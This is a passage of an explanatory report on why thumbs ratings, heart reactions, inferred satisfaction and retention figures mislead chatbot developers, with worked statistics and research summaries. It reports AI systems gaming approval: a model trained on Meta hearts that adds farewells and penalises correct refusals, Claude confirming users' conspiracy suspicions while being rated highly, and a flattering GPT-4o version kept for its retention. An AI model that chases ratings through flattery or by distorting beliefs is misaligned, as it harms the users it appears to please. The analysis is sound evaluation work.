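Thumbs ratings have the same problem. In an invented example, a chatbot has 100 million users, 70% of whom are satisfied. Over a month, 0.8% of the satisfied users and 1.6% of the dissatisfied users leave one honest rating each.

The developer receives 560,000 thumbs-up and 480,000 thumbs-down, so its dashboard shows 54% satisfied. With just over a million ratings, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points. The actual error is 16 points. In Meng's terms, f is 1.04%, ρ is −0.036, the middle term is 9.75 and σ is 0.458:

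−0.036 × 9.75 × 0.458 ≈ −0.16

For yes-or-no questions, the effective sample size depends only on the response rates and p. If d is the difference between the two groups' response rates, then:

effective sample size ≈ (f/d)² / (p(1 − p)) = (1.04/0.8)² / 0.21 ≈ 8

The million ratings are about as accurate as a random sample of eight users. If the chatbot had a billion users, the developer would receive ten million ratings and still see 54%. Making the rating buttons more prominent wouldn't help either if it doubled both response rates, because f and d would double together. If dissatisfied users rated only 1.0% of the time, the dashboard would show 65% and the effective sample size would rise to 88, even with fewer ratings.

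Response rates near 1% are realistic. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) gives 0.5% to 5% as the typical range of feedback rates for deployed language models. Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, took this range from an earlier publication of their own method.

A developer might accept that self-selected feedback gets the level wrong and still trust it to show changes. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, defends large surveys in a similar way. It argues that the Facebook survey was useful for tasks such as deciding where to send resources, for which its effective sample size was in the thousands or tens of thousands a week. Bradley and colleagues are more doubtful. The two big surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, and in March their rankings of the states agreed only weakly with the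 CDC's. The rankings were much better by May, so the surveys' usefulness for comparing states changed within two months.

Changes in thumbs ratings are reliable only if people's rating habits stay the same. In the example, suppose an update reduces true satisfaction from 70% to 60% and the response rates don't change. The dashboard falls from 54% to 43%, which is close to the real drop. Now suppose satisfaction stays at 70%, but a widely shared complaint prompts dissatisfied users to rate 2.4% of the time. The dashboard falls to 44%, so the developer would see nearly the same drop in both cases.

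### Post-stratification

If the developer knows something about the people who responded, it can correct part of the error. **Post-stratification** reweights the groups in a sample so that their shares match those in the target population. In another invented example, users under 35 leave most of the ratings:

| Age group | Share of ratings | Share of users | Approve of the update | Weight per rating |
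|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40/80 = 0.5 |
| 35 and over | 20% | 60% | 40% | 60/20 = 3 |

The raw approval figure is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. Weighting each group by its share of users instead gives 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%, so a majority in favor becomes a narrow majority against.

This correction has a cost, because the result now depends heavily on a few older users whose ratings each count six times as much as a younger user's. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the effective sample size measures the loss:

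effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Of the 1,000 ratings, 800 have a weight of 0.5 and 200 have a weight of 3. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,000, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500, half the number of ratings.

Kish's and Meng's effective sample sizes can differ enormously for the same data. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that Kish's formula counts the precision lost to uneven weights but ignores any remaining bias. The figure of 500 would be right only if reweighting by age had removed all the bias. A report that gives an "effective sample size" should therefore state which formula was used.

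Meng's identity also has a version for weighted data, which shows when weighting reduces the error. The weights in this example multiply the error by about 1.4 unless they also reduce the correlation between responding and the opinion. They have to reduce that correlation by about 29% to keep the error from growing. Weighting by age will reduce it by at least that much if approval differs a lot between age groups, as it does here, but weighting by a characteristic unrelated to approval only adds noise.

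Developers have an advantage over pollsters because they already know each account's country, language, payment plan and frequency of use, whether or not the user leaves ratings. Age is harder to determine because many users never give it.

### Multilevel regression for small groups

Dividing users by age alone is crude. But if a developer divides them into five age bands, 50 countries, ten languages and two payment plans, it has 5,000 groups, and many will contain few ratings or none. An average based on so few ratings is unreliable. For example, a group would show 100% approval if its only four ratings happened to be thumbs-up.

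**Multilevel regression** deals with this by combining each group's own ratings with a prediction based on similar groups. For a small group of older, paying, Portuguese-speaking users in Angola, the model would draw on what it has learned about older users, paying users, Portuguese speakers and Angolans. A simplified form is:

estimate = (n × group's average + k × predicted average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of ratings from the group, and k sets how much weight the prediction gets. The model estimates k from the data, and k is large when groups tend to be alike. If k is 20 and the prediction is 50%, four ratings that are all positive give an estimate of 58%, while 400 give 98%.

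The developer then multiplies each group's estimate by the group's share of the target population and adds up the results. Pollsters call the whole procedure multilevel regression and post-stratification, or MRP. The HUMAINE study of chatbots uses a similar approach to analyze people's choices between models.

### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting cannot correct for a group that left no ratings, because there is nothing to weight. Multilevel regression will produce an estimate for such a group, but the estimate is based entirely on other groups' ratings. If the people who never respond are unusual, which may be why they never respond, the estimate will be wrong, and the error cannot be detected from the ratings.

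The vaccination surveys had gaps of this kind. The Census survey could invite only about 81% of households, because it had no email address or mobile number for the rest. Including even a few people from a group that would otherwise be missing can change a result. When Bradley and colleagues removed the 21 people without home internet from one Axios–Ipsos wave of about 1,000, the estimated vaccination rate rose by half a percentage point, further from the true rate.

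Differences within a group are harder to notice. Weighting assumes that, within each group, people who respond have the same opinions as people who don't respond. *Survey Statistics* (2025), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes this assumption as response being independent of the outcome within groups. If thirty-year-olds who hate an update are twice as likely to rate it as thirty-year-olds who like it, giving thirty-year-olds the correct total weight doesn't correct for that.

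Bradley and colleagues found signs of this problem. The Facebook survey weighted by age and gender but not education. After weighting, people with no more than a high school education made up 21% of its sample, compared with 39% of adults, which helps explain its error. But the Census survey weighted by education and race and was still more than ten points too high in late May. The researchers also reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only the Facebook survey's weighting variables. Its estimate was then 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points too high in the same period. Because the weighting variables were the same, most of that gap must have come from who took part.

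Morandi and Viswanathan studied the same problem in feedback to language models, using simulated ratings. They started with about 10,000 model responses that GPT-4 had scored, and counted a response as good if it scored at least 7 out of 10. 62.5% were good. They grouped the responses into 18 topics, simulated which responses would receive feedback, and tried to estimate the percentage of good responses from that feedback alone.

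When only the topic affected the chance of feedback, the raw average was off by 2.5 percentage points, and weighting by topic reduced the error to 0.2 points. When users were up to ten times as likely to rate a bad response as a good one within the same topic, the raw average fell to 26%, and weighting raised it only to 38%, still 25 points too low. A hierarchical model, which pools information between topics, did no better, at 36%, and its uncertainty range of 33% to 40% excluded the right answer.

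A version of the model with assumptions about people's rating habits reached 55%, with a range of 38% to 72%. It assumed that people rate about 7% of good responses and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate bad ones. Morandi and Viswanathan write that any developer can read such figures off its dashboard, but a dashboard shows only the number of thumbs up and thumbs down. To calculate the share of bad responses that people rated, the developer would need to know the total number of bad responses, which is the unknown quantity. The assumptions also suited the simulation, in which the rating rate for good responses ranged from 2% to 12% and averaged 7%. The test shows that knowing people's rating habits would solve much of the problem, but the developer would still have to find out what those habits are.

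### Prompting a random set of users

A developer can measure these habits by asking randomly chosen users for ratings. Suppose the developer of the earlier chatbot, where 70% of users are satisfied, sends a rating prompt to 5,000 users chosen at random. Of the dissatisfied users, 33% respond, still slightly more than the 30% of satisfied users who do. The developer receives about 1,545 ratings, and 68% of them are positive.

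The prompted answers give an estimate of 68%, which is 2 points below the truth, while the million volunteered ratings gave 54%, which is 16 points below it. The prompted answers are more accurate because the ratio between the two response rates is much closer to 1. The developer can also use the 14-point difference between the two results to estimate the bias in its ordinary ratings.

The developer can then calculate how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings. If 68 million users are satisfied and 560,000 of them clicked thumbs-up, about 0.82% of satisfied users left a rating. The other 32 million left 480,000 thumbs-down, a rate of 1.5%. Dissatisfied users are therefore about 1.8 times as likely to rate, and the developer can correct next month's ratings by counting each thumbs-down as 0.55 of a thumbs-up. With enough prompts, it can do this separately for each country or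 language.

When a developer prompts people for feedback, it should choose users at random, not messages. Some people may click whichever thumb closes the window fastest, and Meng's identity doesn't cover answers that people don't mean. A prompt shown straight after a reply also records only a first impression, which is what misled OpenAI in April 2025. And prompts reach only people who use the model. For everyone else, a developer needs something like a probability panel, which surveys people drawn at random from a list that covers the population.

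Most people will ignore a request for feedback, and they may differ from those who answer. *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (Bailey, 2025) describes how to check for this difference by randomly varying how strongly people are encouraged to respond. Pollsters for the New York Times did something similar in Wisconsin in 2022 by offering a randomly chosen group $30 to take part.

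Suppose a chatbot's developer picks users at random and sends half of them a single prompt, and 20% answer, of whom 62% are satisfied. It sends the other half a prompt and two reminders, and 40% answer, of whom 66% are satisfied. Since the halves were alike, the reminders must have brought in another 20% of users, and about 70% of these must be satisfied to raise the average to 66%. Users who answered only after reminders are happier than those who answered without them, so the users who never answered are probably happier too. If they are as satisfied as those who needed reminders, overall satisfaction is about 68%.

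Bailey's method replaces that last guess with a statistical model. In a 2019 survey of American adults, it estimated support for Donald Trump in the Midwest at 10 percentage points higher than ordinary weighting did. This may mean that his supporters were less willing to answer, but the difference could also arise if the method's main assumption is wrong. That assumption, which Bailey acknowledges may fail, is that the extra push to answer works equally well on people with different opinions. A reminder worded "What went wrong?" would break it by attracting unhappy users. Offering free messages might break it too, since they are worth most to people who already like the product.

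A developer could also measure the bias once and keep applying the same correction. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, tried this with a 60,000-person survey conducted before the 2024 US presidential election. The survey had matched its respondents to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race, but its estimate of Trump's vote in Texas, from 4,222 respondents, was still only about as accurate as one expected from a random sample of 19 people. Correcting each state's estimate with the average 2016 value of ρ, the correlation between responding to the survey and voting for Trump, reduced the typical error from 13 percentage points to 5.

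Chooi attributes this success to how little ρ had changed in eight years, and warns that it might not last. A chatbot developer has less reason to expect ρ to stay stable, because an update that annoys people can change who leaves ratings in a single weekend. A few thousand random prompts every week would be a safer basis for the correction than one large study.

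## Reading thumbs ratings and reactions inside the chat

Asking a random set of users for ratings helps make the raters more representative, but their ratings are still hard to interpret. A thumbs-down on a pasta recipe could mean that the quantities were wrong, that the reply was too long, or that the user is vegan and hadn't said so. The click records only whether the user liked that reply at that moment, not why. A missing rating is even harder to interpret, since the user may have liked the reply or disliked it.

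### How many replies get a rating

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained language models on the hearts that users of its Meta AI chatbot can leave by holding a finger on a reply. About 0.1% of replies get one. Hearts are most common in personal writing, recommendations and what the researchers call "AI bonding", and people often use them to end a conversation warmly.

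ChatGPT users rated roughly 0.12% of replies, or one in 800, between June 2024 and June 2025, according to an estimate based on numbers that Chatterji and colleagues published for another purpose. In a sample of one in 10,000 conversations from that year, they found about 60,000 rated replies that the user had followed with another message, which scales up to 600 million. Daily traffic grew from 451 million messages to 2.6 billion over the same period, for a total of something like 500 billion messages. The true rate is probably higher, because this count misses every rating on the last reply of a conversation.

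The share of replies that get a rating is easily confused with the share of users who leave one. The average ChatGPT user sent about 26 messages a week in July 2025. If 0.12% of replies are rated, that comes to one rating per user every seven or eight months. If everyone were equally inclined to rate, about one user in eight would leave a rating in a given month. If the same number of ratings came from users who left ten each, only about one user in 75 would leave any, and a simple count of thumbs would count each of them ten times. A developer can give each of these users equal weight by averaging each person's ratings before averaging across people.

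No developer appears to publish rating rates by age, country, language or payment plan. Without them, nobody outside the company can calculate a representation ratio for the people who rate, and even the direction of the bias is uncertain. In Chatterji and colleagues' sample, 86% of the ratings were thumbs-up, whereas Morandi and Viswanathan assumed in their simulation that annoyed users click more. Contented users may rate more readily, or most replies may be good. People who dislike a reply may also click thumbs-down and leave, which would exclude them from a sample of conversations that continued.

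### Training a model to earn hearts

Developers have good reason to want this kind of data. The usual alternative is to pay annotators to compare replies under written guidelines, and Han and colleagues point out that annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities.

To turn hearts into a reward signal, the researchers collected a million replies from real conversations and labeled each one 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if not. They trained a small language model to estimate p, the probability of a heart, from the reply and up to ten preceding turns of the conversation. Training minimizes a penalty of −log(p) for each reply with a heart and −log(1 − p) for each reply without one. Because hearts are rare, the researchers raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data from 0.1% to 10%. The model's estimates of p are therefore much too high, but they can still be used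 to rank replies.

The label 0 covers both replies that users hated and replies they liked but didn't react to. In ordinary traffic, 999 of every 1,000 replies would get this label, and most of them are presumably fine.

Meta's researchers proposed the resulting score as a pre-launch check. For each of ten earlier models, they averaged the score over the same 10,000 prompts, and the averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in rates of heart reactions recorded in A/B tests. This is good evidence that the score predicts hearts, but the evidence that hearts measure satisfaction is weaker. A ten-point increase in a new user's heart ratio on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, but cheerful people may be more likely both to give hearts and to stay active.

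The researchers also used the score to train three versions of a model. Each version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, the version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. If users gave hearts to about 0.1% of the zero-weight version's replies, which was the overall average, the larger gain is about three extra hearts per 10,000 replies. Both versions trained on hearts scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and the one with the heavier weight lost more helpfulness.

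The most visible change was a bubblier tone. When the researchers pushed the training too far, the model began to end its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so a farewell can get one whether or not the answer was good. Correct refusals also scored lower, because users rarely react warmly to being refused. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the problem. OpenAI misjudged a similar balance between rewards when it added thumbs data in April 2025.

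### Satisfaction inferred from the next message

Since so few people click, developers also look for signs of satisfaction in what users write next. Chatterji and colleagues built an "interaction quality" classifier, a language model that reads the user's next message and labels the exchange Good, Bad or Unknown. A reply of "perfect, thanks" would presumably count as Good, and "that's not what I asked" as Bad. In late 2024 there were about three Good exchanges for every Bad one, and by July 2025 there were more than four.

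| Topic | Good exchanges per Bad one | Good as a share of Good and Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Self-expression | more than 7 | more than 87% |
| Technical help | 2.7 | 73% |
| Multimedia, such as making images | 1.7 | 63% |

The ratios reflect both how good the replies were and how easily users could tell. When code fails to run or a picture shows a hand with six fingers, the user notices at once and complains, but it can take months to find out that advice about a marriage was bad. The ratios therefore don't show that ChatGPT is better at discussing feelings than at fixing computers.

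The labels are also unreliable. The researchers compared them with human judgments on 149 public conversations, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.14 between the classifier and the people, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.27. Agreement among the people was only slightly higher, at 0.20, perhaps partly because they saw only the user's messages and not ChatGPT's replies, which were often long or technical.

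The comparison with real thumbs is somewhat more encouraging. After a thumbs-up, the user's next message was 9.5 times as likely to be Good as Bad. After a thumbs-down, however, Good and Bad were about equally likely. Leaving aside the Unknown cases, 100 ratings would look roughly like this:

| | Next message Good | Next message Bad |
|---|---|---|
| 86 thumbs-up | 78 | 8 |
| 14 thumbs-down | 7 | 7 |

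About half of the Bad labels would follow a thumbs-up. Some of these would be mistakes by the classifier, and others may come from users who liked a reply and then found a fault in it. A developer therefore cannot use the classifier to pick out the individual replies that people disliked. It may still help the developer follow broad trends if its mistakes stay about the same from month to month.

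### Complaints and corrections in the conversation

A user who asks for labels on a chart's axes shows that the first chart fell short and explains how to fix it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied this kind of feedback in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, using two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from Arena, where visitors were testing models, and WildChat comes from people who shared their conversations in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. The researchers labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback, and very little of it was positive.

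The classifier in ChatGPT detected far more satisfaction than Liu and colleagues did, probably in part because they used a broader definition of negative feedback. They counted rephrased questions and requests for more detail, which many users would not think of as complaints. Dashboards that use different definitions could therefore show opposite results for user satisfaction in the same conversations.

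People agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback, with a kappa of 0.70. But when Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Praise was an unreliable guide to good behavior. In each collection, the researchers compared 1,000 prompts that had led to praise with random prompts, and the praised ones were slightly more toxic. When they read the praised prompts, they found that users often thanked the model for answering a request it should have refused. Praise also meant different things in the two collections. Many of the praised prompts in LMSYS were jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, while praise in WildChat tended to follow clear and demanding requests.

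Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that users had complained about, either with or without seeing the complaint, and trained two small models on the results. The complaints improved the models in three of four comparisons on a benchmark of short questions, but made them worse in all four on a benchmark of longer and harder questions.

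Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, suspect that such disappointing results come from the way researchers measure improvement. They made four faulty versions of each of 500 good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail. They also took 1,000 replies that users had complained about in real conversations. A large and a small model then revised each reply, once with the feedback and once without, and another model checked whether the revision had dealt with the problem.

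| Replies to revise | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Small | 26% | 53% |

The feedback on planted errors included the solution. In a smaller test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues told the models only that something was wrong, which is all that a thumbs-down conveys. Both models improved about a third as much as they did when given the solution.

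The researchers also asked a strong model to judge which revision in each pair was better, a common way to score replies automatically. Among the real complaints where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. It seemed to favor improvements in style over corrections of substance. A developer that tests user feedback this way could reject a change that works.

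The evidence from planted errors is stronger than the evidence from real complaints. For real complaints, revisions were judged on whether they did what the user wanted, which favors the revision whose writer had seen the request. These judgments also agreed poorly with human ones (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). The experiment revised single replies and did not train a model on the feedback, so it does not directly overturn Liu and colleagues' training results.

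Before their experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter real complaints by whether each would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model classified 47.9% as applying to everyone, which may be the most important number for judging whom such feedback represents. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of the model's decisions. The complaints that didn't pass the filter were mostly personal wishes, like the vegan's, and a developer should use them to adapt replies for the person who made them, not to change the default for everyone.

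### High ratings for harmful conversations

Even a sincere rating from a typical user can be a poor guide to whether the reply helped them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might weaken people's control over their own lives. Software rated each conversation for three risks: that Claude would distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgments on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions. In one pattern, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In another, it wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word.

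The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe level of any of the three risks received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. The pattern was the same in every subject area, so more generous ratings for personal conversations than for technical ones don't fully explain it.

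When conversations contained signs of actual harm, ratings depended on the kind of harm. If users had evidently come to believe something false, ratings were still above average. If they had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgments against their own values, ratings were well below average, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to the regret many of them expressed. The users with false beliefs mostly did not know that anything had gone wrong, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

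As a rule, approval is decent evidence of benefit when users can see the result before they rate, as with a spreadsheet formula that either works or doesn't. It is weak evidence when the result comes later or when the reply itself affects how users judge it, as with medical reassurance or a verdict on a partner's character. For those replies, developers need another measure of quality, because more thumbs ratings would have the same weakness.

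The study linked each rating to a whole conversation and could not show how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. Self-selection could also explain part of the result. If only half of the users in risky conversations like what they read, but those who do are four times as likely to rate, 80% of the ratings would be thumbs-up, which could easily exceed the average. This objection doesn't refute Sharma and colleagues' narrower point that if people found such replies unpleasant, some sign of it should appear in the ratings.

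A developer would not notice the problem in its overall score. Severe distortion of beliefs, the most common of the three severe risks, occurred in 0.076% of a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. Even if the user clicked thumbs-up in every one of those cases, the score would barely change.

Training on several goals at once seems to reduce the danger without removing it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people prefer, trained with the goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. For 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference, they generated up to 32 replies each and kept the one the model scored highest. This did not much change how common harmful replies were. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the test provides no evidence that such a model would correct the bias in raw thumbs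 ratings.

### People missing from the ratings

The message data that Chatterji and colleagues analyzed exclude business accounts and people who opt out of training, among others. If a developer tunes a model on consumer ratings and then sells it to hospitals and law firms, staff there get a model adjusted to other people's preferences.

The same data exclude deleted conversations, and people may be especially likely to delete the ones they regret. Methods that infer feedback from a user's next message also miss anyone who gave up without writing one. When Claude tells a user that her boyfriend is a narcissist, the boyfriend can't rate that response.

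The mix of people and topics in rated conversations can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations made up a growing share of rated ones during 2025, with a sharp rise around June. They could not tell whether the cause was a change in Claude, in its users, or in which users left ratings. One possible explanation they suggest is that better models make fewer basic mistakes and so receive fewer complaints about them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 400 are complaints about faulty code. If the code complaints halve, the same 50 risky conversations rise from 5% to 6.25% of the total.

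### Checks on a rating signal

None of these problems is visible in the ratings alone, so each check has to bring in something from outside.

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Read the replies with the highest predicted ratings | Farewells, flattery or other phrases that earn clicks without helping |
| Score a set of correct refusals | The reward signal marks them down |
| Compare ratings with separate tests of accuracy and safety | Ratings rise while the other scores fall |
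| Find the thumbs-up share for conversations that a separate classifier flags as harmful | It is as high as the average, or higher |
| Track topics and types of user among the ratings each month | The mix changes when overall use has not |
| Ask some users again a week later | Approval drops once they have seen the results |

The first three would have revealed the problem with Meta's heart reactions, and the fourth is the comparison Sharma and colleagues made. Asking people again later is the most direct test of whether their approval lasts, though those who have adopted a false belief may be just as pleased with it a week later.

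Another test is to reverse one fact in a good reply and see whether the predicted rating falls, but this is easier to pass than it looks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that their judge preferred an original answer to a copy with one planted error at least 96% of the time. When it compared two revisions by the large model that also differed in wording and style, and only one had fixed the error, it chose the correct one just 55% of the time. The test should therefore pair a plain, correct reply with a polished, faulty one, since a model trained on ratings learns from that kind of choice.

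## Reading engagement tests and retention figures

Most users never click thumbs up or thumbs down, but almost all of them leave a record of when they opened the app and when they stopped using it. Developers treat these records as implicit feedback, mainly by comparing versions in A/B tests and tracking retention.

### How an A/B test works

Suppose a developer wants to know whether shorter replies would bring people back more often. Software randomly assigns each user who opens the app to either the current version or one with shorter replies, and the user keeps that version throughout the test. Because the assignment is random, the two groups are alike on average, so if their return rates differ by more than chance would explain, the shorter replies must be the cause.

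The developer also needs a metric, such as the share of users who return the next day, and a unit of analysis, which is what counts as one observation. Since the software assigned users, the unit should be the user. An analyst who takes 100 messages from each of 1,000 users and treats them as 100,000 observations will be overconfident, because one person's messages resemble each other. If the correlation between a person's messages is 0.1, the standard correction is to divide the total by 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 9,200 independent messages.

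The developer needs to set the duration and the decision rule before the test starts. It might run the test for two weeks and launch the shorter replies if the return rate rises by more than chance would explain and no safety score falls. With 500,000 users in each group, return rates of 40.0% for the old version and 40.3% for the new one differ by about three times the standard error, so the new version would meet the return-rate condition. An analyst who checks the results every morning and stops the test at the first good one will often mistake noise for an improvement.

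The test avoids the self-selection in thumbs ratings because nobody has to volunteer an opinion. Someone who hates the shorter replies but says nothing is still counted when they stay away. But the test leaves out people who had already left or who don't open the app while it runs, and some of the people it includes may affect the result much more than others.

### Counting visits and counting people

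In an invented example, each version has 100 users, 10 heavy and 90 light. With the old version, each heavy user visits 10 times a week and each light user visits once. With the new version, heavy users visit 10% more often and light users 5% less often. Each light user then makes 19 visits in 20 weeks instead of 20, so four or five light users don't visit in a typical week.

| Metric | Old version | New version | Change |
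|---|---|---|---|
| Total visits in a week | 190 | 195.5 | +2.9% |
| Visits per user assigned to the version | 1.90 | 1.96 | +2.9% |
| Visits per user who came that week | 1.90 | 2.05 | +7.7% |
| Users on an average day* | 20.0 | 20.1 | +0.4% |
| Users who came at least once that week | 100 | 95.5 | −4.5% |
| Average change, each person counted once | | | −3.5% |

*If heavy users make two visits on each day they come.

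Heavy users make 52.6% of the visits, so total visits rise by 0.526 × 10% − 0.474 × 5% = 2.9%, even though 90% of users visit less often. Heavy users are 10% of the people, so if each person counts equally, the average percentage change is 0.1 × 10% − 0.9 × 5% = −3.5%.

Despite its name, "visits per user" gives heavy users more influence than light ones. If total visits are divided by all 100 users, someone who visits ten times as often as another user has ten times the influence on the result. Dividing by only the users who came that week is worse, because the figure goes up when light users stay away.

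Nobody can observe the same person using both versions at once, so the developer has to estimate the per-person change of −3.5%. To do this, the developer can group users by how often they visited in the month before the test, compare the versions within each group, and weight each group by its number of people. Grouping users by visits during the test would not work, because the version they get may affect how often they visit.

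### Short tests and light users

A short test also over-represents frequent visitors. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, call this heavy-user bias. In their example, 100 of a website's 200 users visit every day, and the other 100 each have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test would include about 150 people, two-thirds of them daily users.

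In their model, a person who visits on any given day with probability p appears in a test of k days with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For people who come about once a week or once a month, this gives:

| Typical use | 1-day test | 7-day test | 14-day test | 28-day test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 14% | 66% | 88% | 99% |
| Once a month | 3% | 21% | 38% | 61% |

How this affects the result depends on the metric. For a daily average per person, such as clicks, the measured effect under the model equals the true effect divided by the share of users who appear. If 80% appear, the measured effect is 25% too large, but its direction is still correct.

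A metric that counts each person once can still have the wrong sign. Suppose a change to the 200-user website raises the share of useful answers by 4 percentage points for daily users and lowers it by 5 points for the others. The average effect across all 200 is a loss of half a point, but a one-day test would show a gain of about one point.

Doubling the length of the test only halves the bias. The bias also depends on how many people use the product very rarely, and Wang and colleagues say that many websites have a lot of these users. Long tests also have other problems. For example, a person who never logs in and clears the browser's cookies can be counted as a new user and placed in the other group.

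Wang and colleagues propose a correction based on the jackknife, a statistical method that recalculates a result with part of the data left out. If h(k) is the result of a k-day test and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/k, then

corrected result = k × h(k) − (k − 1) × h(k − 1)

This works because h(k) is roughly a + b/k, where a is the true effect and b/k is the error. Multiplying each estimate by its number of days makes the error b in both, so subtracting one from the other removes it. To reduce noise, the method leaves out each day in turn and averages the results.

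In simulated 14-day tests with a true effect of 0.333, the ordinary estimate was too high by 0.022 on average, and the corrected one was off by 0.002, which is small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers added a novelty effect, in which users responded more strongly at first, the correction cut the error from 0.037 to 0.013. They also report that the corrected estimates came closer to long-term results on several real datasets, but give no figures.

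The method assumes that the change does not affect how often people visit, so it is poorly suited to retention tests. Wang and colleagues advise comparing the average number of active days in the two groups before using the method. The HH version of GPT-4o, which brought people back more often, would probably have failed that check. The correction only makes up for light users' absence from the sample, so they still count for less than heavy users in total visits.

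### Return visits as a goal at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff once cared mainly about whether their demonstrations impressed people. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm, which it later bought, to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of the chatbot. The decision was controversial because some colleagues did not see why usage mattered. Two years later, OpenAI approved HH despite its own testers' doubts, partly because of how often users returned.

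After the rollback, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that spending less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that the product had worked. OpenAI still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly.

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company pays attention to return visits "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

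A target for daily users is partly a target for how often each person comes:

daily users = weekly users × average days of use per week / 7

If weekly users visit on an average of three days a week, OpenAI could meet a 5% goal by attracting 5% more people or by getting the same people to visit on 3.15 days. The total doesn't distinguish between these two very different achievements.

Wong has a point, since people seldom keep going back to a tool that wastes their time. But they also return out of habit, because their employer chose the product, or because the last answer was wrong. A model that answers a tax question correctly the first time may get one visit, while a worse model gets three. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* makes a similar argument against advertising in chatbots. It says that time spent and frequency of return "aren't necessarily aligned with being genuinely helpful",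 because the most useful exchange may be a short one.

In a March interview, BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), the host asked Turley to divide 100 points among his metrics. He put them all on long-term retention, which he described as whether enough people come back in three months. He also looks at weekly users, and said that no single number was enough to optimize for. Novelty and flattery are less likely to bring people back after three months than after a day, so three-month retention is probably a better measure than the one that favored HH, though it also counts people who come back because they have become dependent on the chatbot.

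Growth figures still matter at OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* reports that in February 2026 Altman told staff ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that ChatGPT missed its target of reaching one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that subscriber cancellations remained a challenge.

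### The affective use study

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had already studied whether the people who use ChatGPT most are better off. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) examines conversations and a survey on the platform. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial in full.

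The survey received 4,076 responses in November 2024. Of these, 1,743 came from heavy users of ChatGPT's voice feature, each of whom had been among its top 1,000 users on at least one day, and 2,333 came from randomly selected voice users. The heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority in either group did. People chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on the website, although the voice feature had started on phones.

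The contrast was sharper when automated classifiers analyzed the conversations of about 6,000 heavy voice users. For most of these users, most emotional cues, such as affection or seeking support, rarely or never appeared. The cues appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

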